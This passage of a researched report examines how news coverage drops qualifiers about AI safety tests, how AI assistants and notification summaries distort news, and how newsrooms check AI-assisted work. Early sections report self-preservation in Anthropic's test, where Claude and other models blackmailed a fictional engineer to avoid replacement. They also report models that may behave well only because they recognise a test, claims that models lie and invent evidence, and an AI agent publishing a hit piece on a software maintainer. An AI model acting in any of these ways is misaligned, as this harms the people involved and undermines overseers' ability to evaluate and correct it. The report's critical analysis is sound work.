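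The Vibes wrote that Claude "apparently" blackmailed an engineer, and The Pen PK wrote that it "reportedly" did. Both words cast doubt on whether the event happened, but readers needed to know that it happened in a test. BGR went furthest from its source. It called AI "entirely unhinged" and added that models lie to users even when nobody pushes them. Its example was Google's AI search getting the date wrong, which is an error but doesn't show an intention to deceive.

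The Pen PK's "typically" is arguably closer than AFP's "only emerges" to what the AFP story as a whole supports. "Only emerges" fits the blackmail, but the same article quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, on users who report that models lie to them and make up evidence. Dramatic wording also hid how broad the finding was. AFP presented the case as one about Claude, but Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic had by then tested 16 models, and that models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or similar acts when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

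### A risk reported as solved

Qualifiers can disappear from good news too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues described how Anthropic had changed its training to stop the blackmail. In a shorter post for the public, the company reported that newer models had a perfect score on the test. It also wrote on X that it believed the behavior originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

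The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic claimed to have eliminated blackmail by its models, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* quoted the company's "We believe", but then called the problem solved and concluded that the models no longer blackmail "in any case", which a score of zero in one set of scenarios does not support.

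Two of the missing qualifiers were in a footnote. As Silicon Canals pointed out, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was slightly above zero, though below 1%, and later models' training data may have included descriptions of the test. The second qualifier matters more, because a model that recognises the blackmail scenario may behave well because it knows it is in a test, so its result may not show how it would behave otherwise. In the 2025 system card, Anthropic had already identified models recognising fictional scenarios as a major risk in such assessments.

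An artificial test can overstate a danger by leaving the model no decent option, or understate it by being too obviously a test. An editor who writes "in a simulation" only when the result is alarming therefore biases readers towards calm.

Some headlines also dropped hedges about the cause. The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, states the cause more firmly than the company believed it, though the line under it says that Anthropic "think" they have found the reason. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) kept more qualifiers in its short opening paragraph without making it dull, describing a "theoretical testing scenario" and training text that Anthropic "thinks" was the main cause.

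The drone story could lead to the same mistake in reverse. Readers who learned that no drone had killed anyone, even in simulation, might conclude that the danger was also imaginary. Hamilton's notice did not support that conclusion, because he still considered the outcome plausible.

### Quotations that nobody said

The Pen PK's version of the AFP story has eight quotations, and six are worded differently from AFP's. Some changes are slight, such as "advancing" for "moving". Others alter the meaning. In AFP's story, Hobbhahn relays what users report, but in The Pen PK he himself asserts that "these models are lying to users and inventing evidence". In both versions, Michael Chen of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a question as open, but in The Pen PK his quotation is reworded and the sentence before it now has "experts" warning of broader deception. The site does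 not explain who or what changed the words.

In February 2026 Ars Technica, a well-regarded technology site, published invented quotations in a story about AI. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, had rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun, which he identified as an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. The account then published a post accusing him of gatekeeping. Shambaugh wrote about this on his blog, and on Friday 13 February Ars Technica ran an article under two bylines with quotations attributed to the blog.

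Some of the sentences Ars Technica attributed to Shambaugh were fabricated. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he wrote that he had never said or written them and that nobody at Ars had contacted him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one of the quotes, two fluent sentences about how hard it will be to separate human intent from machine output. A software maintainer might well say this, so nothing in the quote would have alerted an editor.

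Ars Technica took the article down the same day. In an *Editor's Note* (2026) published on 15 February, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the quotations a serious failure of the site's standards and wrote that a review of recent work had found no other cases.

Benj Edwards, Ars Technica's senior AI reporter, took responsibility. According to Harrison Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Edwards was working from bed with a fever and had tried an experimental tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him understand why, and mistook the resulting paraphrase for Shambaugh's own words. Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had made up plausible quotations because it could not open his blog, which blocks AI agents.

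Edwards said that he and his co-author wrote the article themselves and that the co-author had no part in the mistake. AI-detection software might well have passed the article, since a model wrote only a few of its sentences. Searching Shambaugh's post for each quotation would have revealed the problem in a minute or two. Ars has since dismissed Edwards, as TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* also reports.

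The headline of the withdrawn article also lost a qualifier, presenting as fact that an AI agent had published a hit piece after a routine rejection. 404 Media's reporter saw no way to know whether MJ Rathbun was an agent acting alone or a person pretending to be one. Shambaugh thought the text was clearly machine-generated, but accepted that a human might have told the agent to write it.

Edwards was an expert on this kind of error and had a rule against it, but he still made it. Others have too. Tobitt records that The New York Times presented an AI summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Putting a paraphrase in quotation marks is a particularly harmful way to lose a qualifier, because readers assume the quotation includes any limits the speaker put on the claim.

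### Exaggeration in health news

Nobody knows how typical the drone and blackmail stories are, but there are good measurements of where exaggeration of health research starts. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, BMJ, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. The study counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the paper.

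| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, after an exaggerated release | News stories that had it, after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If every press release had led to the same number of stories, about 69% of the stories with inflated causal claims would have followed a release that was already inflated (0.33 × 0.81, compared with 0.67 × 0.18 for the rest). Journalists added some exaggeration, but most of it was already in the releases. The study cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the stories, because some findings may be easy for anyone to exaggerate.

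Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested the cause directly in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with nine press offices. They randomly assigned 312 press releases to keep their wording, have their main claims matched to the evidence, gain an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, or have both changes. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

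The researchers proposed better wording for a randomly chosen group of press releases. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories based on those releases and 52% of stories based on the others. Press officers did not always accept the suggestions, and some releases in the comparison group were already cautious. Grouping the releases by their actual wording gave 60% for cautious releases and 32% for the rest. This comparison is less reliable, because releases whose writers chose caution may differ in other ways.

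Caveats carried over from press releases to news stories less often than headlines did. About 20% of stories repeated a release's statement about causality when there was one, and none added it when there was not. Cautious releases did not get less coverage, and Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) found in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* that readers noticed caveats without finding the stories less interesting.

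Language models also tend to drop qualifiers. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They checked whether the summaries turned statements about a study's patients into statements about patients in general, the past tense into the present, or findings into recommendations. For example, "The drug reduced pain in 40 adults" might become "The drug reduces pain".

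When summarizing, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 made overly broad claims in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of such a claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. Asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are out of date, but the result about prompting is still a useful warning to editors. In the Danish simulation, an instruction that listed what to keep did reduce losses, so perhaps it is more effective to name the important details than to ask for accuracy.

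The health findings apply to AI news in one respect, because "in mice" and "in a simulation" both limit a claim and are both easy to cut. "Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer in most runs of a test" became "AI system resorts to blackmail". The headline changes one model to any system and the past tense to the present, as Peters and Chin-Yee's models did, though people wrote headlines like this long before language models could.

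The blackmail case differs from the usual health story because Anthropic's document already contained the caveats, so the BMJ result would suggest mostly careful coverage. But a university press release is a page or two written for journalists, whereas Anthropic's system card is a long technical document with the blackmail test on its 28th page. Reporters who never open it depend on whoever summarised it first. An AI company also has more mixed motives than a university. An alarming test can make its model look powerful and its safety team look honest, while a reassuring one helps sales, so the company's wording could lean either way. That wording reaches many readers because industry is already the largest outside source in AI news.

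### Effects on what people believe

Polls show more worry about AI than before ChatGPT, but they can't show that news coverage caused it. Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Ryazanov and colleagues found that coverage grew tenfold in the year of the rise and linked AI with danger more often, but millions of people also first used a chatbot that year.

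Pew ran its 2025 survey in June, a few weeks after the first blackmail reports, and the figure did not go up. That suggests a single alarming story has little effect on general attitudes, however many outlets copy it. But a question this broad could easily miss a change in beliefs about one particular danger.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a headline. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, with 10,800 participants in total. They tested the common complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about harms it already causes, such as bias, and some about its benefits.

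Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about present harms. In every group, people worried much more about present harms than about extinction. A false report about a killer drone is therefore unlikely to make people forget about biased software, but it could still do harm by raising their fear of rogue machines over an event that never happened.

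Participants in these experiments saw headlines briefly and then answered questions, so the results can't show how seeing similar stories every week for a year affects someone. The headlines also differed in subject rather than accuracy. To measure the effect of a lost qualifier, researchers would have to keep the finding constant and vary only the stated conditions. One group could read AFP's sentence about Claude and the engineer, a second the same sentence with the words "in a fictional test that left it no other way to survive", and a third heise online's report that the models no longer blackmail at all. Comparing the first two groups would show how much leaving out those words exaggerates the risk in readers' minds, and the third group's answers would show whether a falsely reassuring report persuades readers as much as a falsely alarming one.

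## How AI assistants and summaries redistribute the news

After an outlet publishes a story, software increasingly rewrites it again before people read it. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of people worldwide used AI chatbots for news, up three points in a year, and 16% of those under 35 did, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). In Britain, one in five people use AI of some kind to get news, according to Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026).

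AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions in a conversation. Google's AI Overviews put a generated summary above the search results, and some phones summarize news alerts. In each case the reader sees new text that no editor has read.

### From a question to one answer

When someone asks an assistant about the news, the software usually turns the question into a search and gets back a ranked list of pages. It picks a few and passes some or all of their text to a language model, which writes a single answer with links. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested four assistants with the BBC. Journalists found errors at every step.

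An AI assistant's search may miss the best article because many publishers block AI companies' software. It may also return an old one. Asked about bird flu, Microsoft's Copilot relied on a BBC page from 2006 and said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

An assistant's choice of pages can also favour an interested party. When the German broadcaster DW asked what the chipmaker Nvidia was famous for, half of Gemini's sources came from Nvidia, and DW's journalist thought the answer read much like a press release. A human reporter who relied that heavily on the company's website would be practising churnalism.

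Summarizing can remove qualifiers. ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Researchers had closely studied only 29 of the 219 and found an effect in 25 of them. Leaving out the 29 made the share look like 11%, when it was 86% of the events studied.

AI assistants can also credit a view to the wrong source. Copilot attributed a view about climate change and forest fires to the German broadcaster ZDF, but the view came from an Imperial College London researcher whom ZDF had quoted.

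### The public broadcasters' test

In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some broadcasters added local questions, bringing the total to more than 3,000 answers, but the published percentages are mostly based on the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

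The journalists rated 45% of these answers as having at least one significant issue. Counting smaller issues as well, the share was 81%.

| Significant issue | All answers | Differences between assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | Gemini 76%, Copilot 37%, ChatGPT 36%, Perplexity 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | Gemini 72%, ChatGPT 24%, Copilot 15%, Perplexity 15% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | All between 18% and 22% |
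| Missing context | 14% | Copilot 23%, the others around 10% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | All between 6% and 8% |
| Added opinion that readers could attribute to the broadcaster (answers that used its content) | 6% | Gemini 11% |
| Inaccurate quotations (answers that contained any) | 12% | Gemini 20%, Copilot 4% |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall share of answers with a significant issue, which falls to about 34% when Gemini is excluded. In more than half of its answers, Gemini named a broadcaster as its source without a link that would let readers check.

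The test may have encouraged this, because each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The EBU suspects that Gemini's answers credited those sources without actually using them. Few people phrase their questions that way, so this fault may be rarer in everyday use. The instruction is less likely to have caused the accuracy problems, which affected all four assistants about equally.

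The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they compete with the assistants for audiences and were judging how software had treated their own work. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, perhaps because some graded more strictly, though language could also explain the difference. The journalists did not grade ordinary news articles by the same rules, so the test cannot show how much worse an assistant is than a newspaper.

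Results varied widely by type of question. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, as did 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of those about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Old articles do the most harm when the facts keep changing. For example, several assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death.

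The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Among answers to the BBC's questions, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in six months. The samples were small (362 answers, then 237), and some products had changed from paid to free versions, so the results are better evidence that the share fell than of how much it fell.

### Tests of newer models

According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU and its members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. But the 2025 figures were still being cited in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), and no repeat with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Other organisations have tested newer models with their own questions and standards.

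The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, as Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* puts the error rate at 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

ChatGPT has probably become more accurate. Forum AI counted factual errors of any kind in its answers, yet found fewer than the number of significant errors the broadcasters had found. Gemini shows no clear improvement. Claude had the best average score for source quality, but four in ten of its answers contained an error, so choosing good articles does not guarantee a correct summary.

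The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found some of the same faults as the broadcasters did. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum. But some presented outdated facts as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

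Answers to the same question could also differ from day to day. A newspaper can correct the page its readers saw, but an assistant writes a new text for each person, so a correct answer on Monday won't reach someone who got a wrong one on Sunday and has no reason to ask again.

### False headlines under the BBC's name

Apple introduced AI summaries of iPhone notifications in October 2024. That December, one appeared as a BBC News alert and falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Another shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024). AppleWorld.Today (2025) lists two more false summaries, which stated that the darts player Luke Littler had won a final that had not yet started and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out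 as gay.

After the BBC complained about Apple's notification summaries, Apple at first promised only to make it clearer when its software had written them, according to iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*. In January 2025 Apple switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps, and phones went back to showing the outlets' own alerts.

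The summaries returned with iOS 26 in September 2025. SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26* quotes the new warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headline. Verify Information." Someone glancing at a summary on a locked phone would have to open the article to check it, losing the time the summary was meant to save.

heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* describes a later summary of five news items that began "Cannabis smells everywhere" and went on to Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal. Each point was true, but together they made little sense. The software has only the alert to work with, a sentence or so, and cannot open the article behind it. A model that misreads "arrest warrant" therefore has no second paragraph to put it right.

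In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

### Which outlets assistants cite

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. If four outlets each receive a quarter of all citations, the index is 4 × 25², or 2,500. If one receives 70% and three receive 10% each, it is 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized outlets that would be just as concentrated, which is four in the first case and about two in the second.

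*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares the concentration index for assistants' citations with the one for visits to the same news sites. A ratio of 2 means that citations are twice as concentrated as visits.

| System | Typical ratio, by outlet | Countries where citations were more concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 65 of 76 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 59 of 76 |
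| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 61 of 76 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 51 of 76 |

Some extra concentration is unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few links. The citation counts also come from a commercial panel with mostly English questions, but a smaller collection of real users' questions, 40% of them in other languages, gave similar results.

The most cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries, so the assistants do not simply copy the public's preferences. The correlation between different assistants' choices of outlets was 0.65, far higher than the 0.26 or so that their shared link to popularity would predict. Switching assistants may therefore change a reader's sources less than the number of brands suggests.

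*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) counted citations by company. The 20 most cited news sources received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models and 31.9% of those from Google's. Perplexity's citations were less concentrated among the top sources and went to 1,430 news sources, about twice as many as OpenAI's 707.

Counts like these cannot show how much of the cited news came from agencies, because they assign each citation to the website that carried the article. If an assistant cites five newspapers that all printed the same Reuters report, the index counts five outlets, although only Reuters did the reporting. If citations were assigned to whoever did the reporting, they would probably be more concentrated than the published ratios suggest.

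When people asked assistants questions in their country's own language, state-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with similar traffic. The gap arose because commercial outlets received only 61% of the citations their traffic would predict, while state outlets received about as many as theirs would. Commercial publishers may be more likely to block AI companies, which would leave state media easier to retrieve. The result rests on only 16 countries, and Russia and China account for most of the difference between languages. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, has also found chatbots passing on content from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*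 (2026).

Assistants also sometimes cite AI-written text. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which catalogues faults found by the broadcasters' journalists, includes an answer in which Gemini cited a promotional site that publishes AI-generated news posts. In another answer, about Greenland, Gemini cited a shared Gemini conversation, using the model's own earlier output to support its claim. These are single cases, and the toolkit does not count such citations.

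Assistants that mostly cite a few large outlets may draw on less AI-written text, since large American newspapers publish much less detectable AI text than small ones. An assistant that cites a wider range of sites is more likely to reach the AI-run sites that rewrite other outlets' stories.

### Copies that look like confirmation

Suppose a news agency wrongly reports that a regulator fined a company £5 million, and eight websites publish the story. A ninth outlet sends its own reporter, who gets the correct figure of £3 million. Search software ranks pages by how well they match the question, and the eight copies match about equally well, so if one ranks highly, they can take most of the top places. The model then receives eight passages with the wrong figure and one with the right figure. Unless it can tell that the eight have one origin, the wrong figure looks much better supported.

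A reader who compares two newspapers can make the same mistake, but an assistant that made it would give the wrong figure to everyone who asked.

Software can easily discard word-for-word duplicates, but not reworded copies. Judging by the scores in the Danish simulation, a similarity cut-off of 0.85 would remove a typical AI rewrite and keep a typical independent report. It would still misclassify some pairs, and any independent report it discarded would be a loss.

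AI assistants can lose the agency credit line that should let readers recognize the same report in different outlets. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF found that Perplexity had written "According to RTBF" above information from articles that came almost entirely from news agencies, although RTBF had credited the agencies in its byline. A reader who saw the same AFP report credited to RTBF in one answer and to a French newspaper in another would reasonably count two sources.

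Repetition may also have led ChatGPT to misquote Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. It quoted him as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war", but he had called them "a very stupid thing to do". Radio-Canada's journalist thought the mistake probably came from several outlets' reports that Trudeau had denounced a "stupid" trade war. If so, ChatGPT had replaced his words with the outlets' paraphrase.

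Neither case shows how much weight models give to repetition. An experiment could measure this by inventing an event and giving a model one report with one figure and a growing number of copies of a second report with a different figure. Some copies would be identical, some reworded, and some would credit the agency that wrote the report. If the model switched to the repeated figure even when every copy credited the same agency, it would be counting pages rather than sources.

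### The case that assistants widen what people read

A concentrated set of citations can make news more uniform across a country while still giving each reader a more varied view. If a country has ten equally popular newspapers and everybody reads one, the index is 1,000 and each person sees a single paper's account. If everybody then switches to an assistant that draws equally on the same four papers for every answer, the index rises to 2,500, but each person gets material from four papers instead of one.

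This helps only if the answer keeps the differences among the four accounts. A Czech Radio article about China's exports reported a debate between two people with opposing views, but Copilot's summary included only one of them. In the Danish simulation, combined articles also tended to drop details that appeared in only one source.

Assistants can also correct a false premise in a reader's question, which a list of links cannot do. In August 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The chatbots did better than the search engines overall, but the AI summaries above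 search results did worse, according to *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026). A year earlier, ten chatbots had repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in an audit by NewsGuard (2025). The questions and products differed, so the two results are only weak evidence of improvement.

Links could take readers to outlets they would never have found otherwise. However, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on them, and an experiment that Carragher cites found that people clicked roughly one link in twenty. Checking an answer is also slow, and some of the broadcasters' journalists needed several hours for a single one.

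Readers who stop at an assistant's answer bring news outlets no advertising or subscription revenue. The Financial Times has reported a fall of 25% to 30% in visits from search, though AI answers may not be the only cause. If outlets respond by cutting reporters, assistants will have fewer original articles to retrieve, and a larger share of what they retrieve will be agency copy.

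## What newsrooms check before publication

Copies of a story spread within minutes and corrections don't reach all of them, so the best time to catch an error is before publication. News organisations' safeguards for AI-assisted work include reviewing machine text, testing tools, restricting what the tools can read, limiting what staff may do with them, verifying writers and running software that looks for machine writing or false claims. Few of these safeguards have public figures on how well they work. AI detectors have known error rates, and results from three publishers' own tests or audits are public. For the rest, most of the evidence comes from failures, which show how a safeguard can fail but not how often it works.

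### Human review

Newsrooms rely mainly on human review. In a Reuters report on AI in the news business, Nathalie Malinarich of the BBC says "there's also always a human in the loop". Reviewers can still miss mistakes, even in versions of their own stories.

McClatchy told its journalists that its Content Scaling Agent "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used the tool to produce a new version of a story about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. According to Columbia Journalism Review, one sentence conflated the experiences of different accusers. The original story's reporters reviewed the new version, as company policy required, and missed the mistake. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, said, however, that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous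 witnesses had made a statement.

On either account, the people who knew the story best approved a sentence that an editor then had to change. Their knowledge may have made the error harder to notice, because the details came from their own reporting and probably looked familiar, and only the link between a detail and a person was wrong.

Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily automation bias, and they studied it in cockpits and control rooms long before newsrooms had language models. People may act on wrong output or stop looking for problems the machine has not flagged. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, argues that the authoritative tone of a hallucinated passage may encourage trust or shallow reading. The article proposes a research framework and does not test editors, but its argument fits the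 Sacramento case. Rare errors are also harder to spot, because an editor who has approved 49 clean drafts has little reason to read the fiftieth closely.

Extra versions of a story give newsrooms more to check. CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026) reports that Ariane Lange, the union's vice chair, described the AI tool as a way to increase the volume of content. More than 30 of the Bee's 40 journalists had taken a stand against it, and the union's reporters were withholding their bylines from the tool's stories.

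Editors can miss errors even when they help write the text. In November 2022 the technology site CNET began using an AI engine to draft short explainers about personal finance. Editors generated the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. According to Tobitt, after one article drew criticism for factual errors, CNET audited all 77 explainers and corrected 41 of them, or 53%. Only a small number needed substantial correction. Others had incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague wording. CNET paused the tool. The engine is now several generations old. CNET published no similar audit of human-written explainers, so the 53% figure doesn't show how much of the problem came from the AI.

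Even experienced editors can publish chatbot errors. Peter Vandermeersch, who had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, used chatbots to summarise reports for his blog about journalism. A journalist at NRC found quotations he could not verify in 15 of 53 posts. Vandermeersch admitted that he had trusted the summaries and attributed words to people who had not said them.

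Careful review reduces the time that AI drafting tools save. The BBC funds around 150 journalists at regional newspapers, who supply more than 250 stories a day. Cooper (2025), in *Accuracy, trust, and style*, estimates that rewriting one in BBC style can take half an hour, so adapting all of them would take about 125 hours a day. Many go unused, partly for that reason. The BBC's Style Assist tool writes a first draft, which a senior journalist reviews, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025). If checking each line against the original took 20 minutes, the tool would save only a third of the time. Skimming the draft in five minutes would save five-sixths of it, so busy editors have a strong incentive to skim.

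The media reporter Riddhi Setty found that earlier AI tools at Cleveland.com had left reporters with more stories than they expected, so they spent more time typing than ever. The site's editor, Chris Quinn, now has an AI rewrite desk and has suggested staffing it with reporters straight out of college, who could learn there what makes a good story. But new reporters are less likely than veterans to notice when the AI names the wrong council member.

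Some editors think the industry expects too much of human review. In *Gen AI and Journalism*, Attard, Davis and colleagues (2025) report that Naja Nielsen of Sweden's public broadcaster SVT argued that requiring a person at every step stops newsrooms from using AI's opportunities and does little about its known problems. The Sacramento and CNET cases support her second point, but they don't show that publishing without review would be any safer, because nobody has counted the errors that reviewers caught.

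Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) allows for output that nobody reads before publication, such as chatbot replies. It calls for clear safeguards, training on verified material and regular monitoring by editors. The newsroom therefore has to test the tool instead of each text.

### Testing the tool

The BBC's test of Style Assist is the most thorough that a newsroom has described. Journalists first helped define hallucinations, false assertions and misquotations. Independent assessors then split 2,400 AI-generated sentences into their component claims and looked for support for each claim in the source material. The team also compared the sentences with human-written equivalents, which CNET's audit had not done. Cooper explains the method clearly enough for other newsrooms to copy it, but gives no error rate. According to the trade publication IBC, the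 BBC concluded after its first public trials that the tools often speed up work but still need human oversight because of the risk of error.

Before launching personalized AI-generated podcasts, the Washington Post had staff mark sample scripts as publishable or not. Between 68% and 84% failed in each of three rounds, according to leaked results that Tani (2025) reported in *‘Iterate through’*. The Post had told testers to fail any script they had doubts about, so the share with real errors was probably lower. But staff described misattributed and invented quotations, and cases where the tool presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own.

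The internal review concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product team still recommended a launch, with a warning that the podcasts could contain errors, and the Post released them in December 2025. A spokesperson said this was how developers build digital products and the podcasts were still in a trial phase. The test found the faults, but the Post had not required the podcasts to pass it before release.

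Mediahuis' *Effective AI* reports that editors changed an average of 30% of the model's output when it was given a long, detailed prompt. After Mediahuis fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 150 examples from its own publishing system, editors changed only 8%. The company says the task and the editors were the same in both cases.

A fall in editing shows that the output came closer to what editors wanted, perhaps mostly in style, but not that the remaining 92% was accurate. Editing would also fall if editors grew used to the tool and read less carefully, a form of automation bias. Mediahuis could test for this by adding a few known errors to the drafts and counting how many the editors found.

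Other trials produced only a count of failures or a single example. Bloomberg introduced AI summaries of its articles in January 2025, and by late March at least 20 articles had their summaries removed after publication, according to The Washington Times (2025). That count doesn't give an error rate without the total number of summaries. The Daily Beast, an American political tabloid, used AI to write its "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that an error got through despite the site's guardrails.

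### Tools limited to trusted text

Some publishers use software that searches their own archive and passes the relevant articles to a model, which writes from them instead of from its training or the open web. This should stop the model from drawing on unreliable web pages and make invented claims easier to trace.

The Danish newspaper Politiken has such a tool for fact boxes, the short lists of background that run beside a story. In May 2025 it published a fact box about an author with errors about his prizes and books. Editor-in-chief Amalie Kestler said that somebody had used an open AI tool instead of the archive tool, and that nobody had checked the result. The archive tool therefore wasn't at fault, but it couldn't prevent such errors while staff had an easier alternative. The published correction linked the errors to tests of new tools based on Politiken's archive, so readers could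 have wrongly blamed the archive tool.

Access to a good archive does not stop a model from inventing things. The American political news company Politico offered paying subscribers a tool that wrote reports from its journalists' work. According to the staff union's complaint, the tool described lobbying by a guild of basket weavers that does not exist. Tani (2025) first reported this in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*. The archive could not have contained an article about that guild, so the tool should have returned nothing.

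Politico's management argued that the AI tool sat outside the newsroom, according to MediaPost's *AI Fail*. On that view, the rules for journalists' work did not cover the tool, although it was built from that work and subscribers were paying for it. The dispute also covered AI summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention. Ponsford (2025) reported in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* that the journalists won in arbitration.

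In 2026 a journalist at another Danish newspaper, Berlingske, used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from one of the paper's earlier articles. The article never reached the tool, which produced made-up material instead of an error message. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs, corrected two quotations and suspended the journalist. Developers could prevent this particular failure by having the software check that it has a source text before it calls the model, and stop if it doesn't.

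### Rules on drafting and quotations

Newsroom rules about AI differ widely, and several publishers found breaches in 2026. Tobitt describes most of the cases in the table, and *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also covers the last case.

| Outlet | Rule | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | No AI-written article text, except in approved special cases | A Harvard economist used AI to condense his column; the paper added a note |
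| The New York Times, freelancers | Nothing that AI has generated, modified or enhanced | A reviewer's AI tool added material from a Guardian review; the paper dropped him |
| Berlingske | AI for research and summaries, but not "direct article production" | The paper suspended the journalist who used made-up quotations |
| Crikey, Australia | No AI | A contributor used ChatGPT to proofread and suggest phrasing; the site removed four articles |
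| Sydney Morning Herald | AI may not write stories for publication | An academic had AI draft a piece from her own research; the paper removed it |
| The Wall Street Journal, opinion pages | Contributors may use AI if the argument is their own | A hedge fund founder said he writes everything with AI; the paper defended him |

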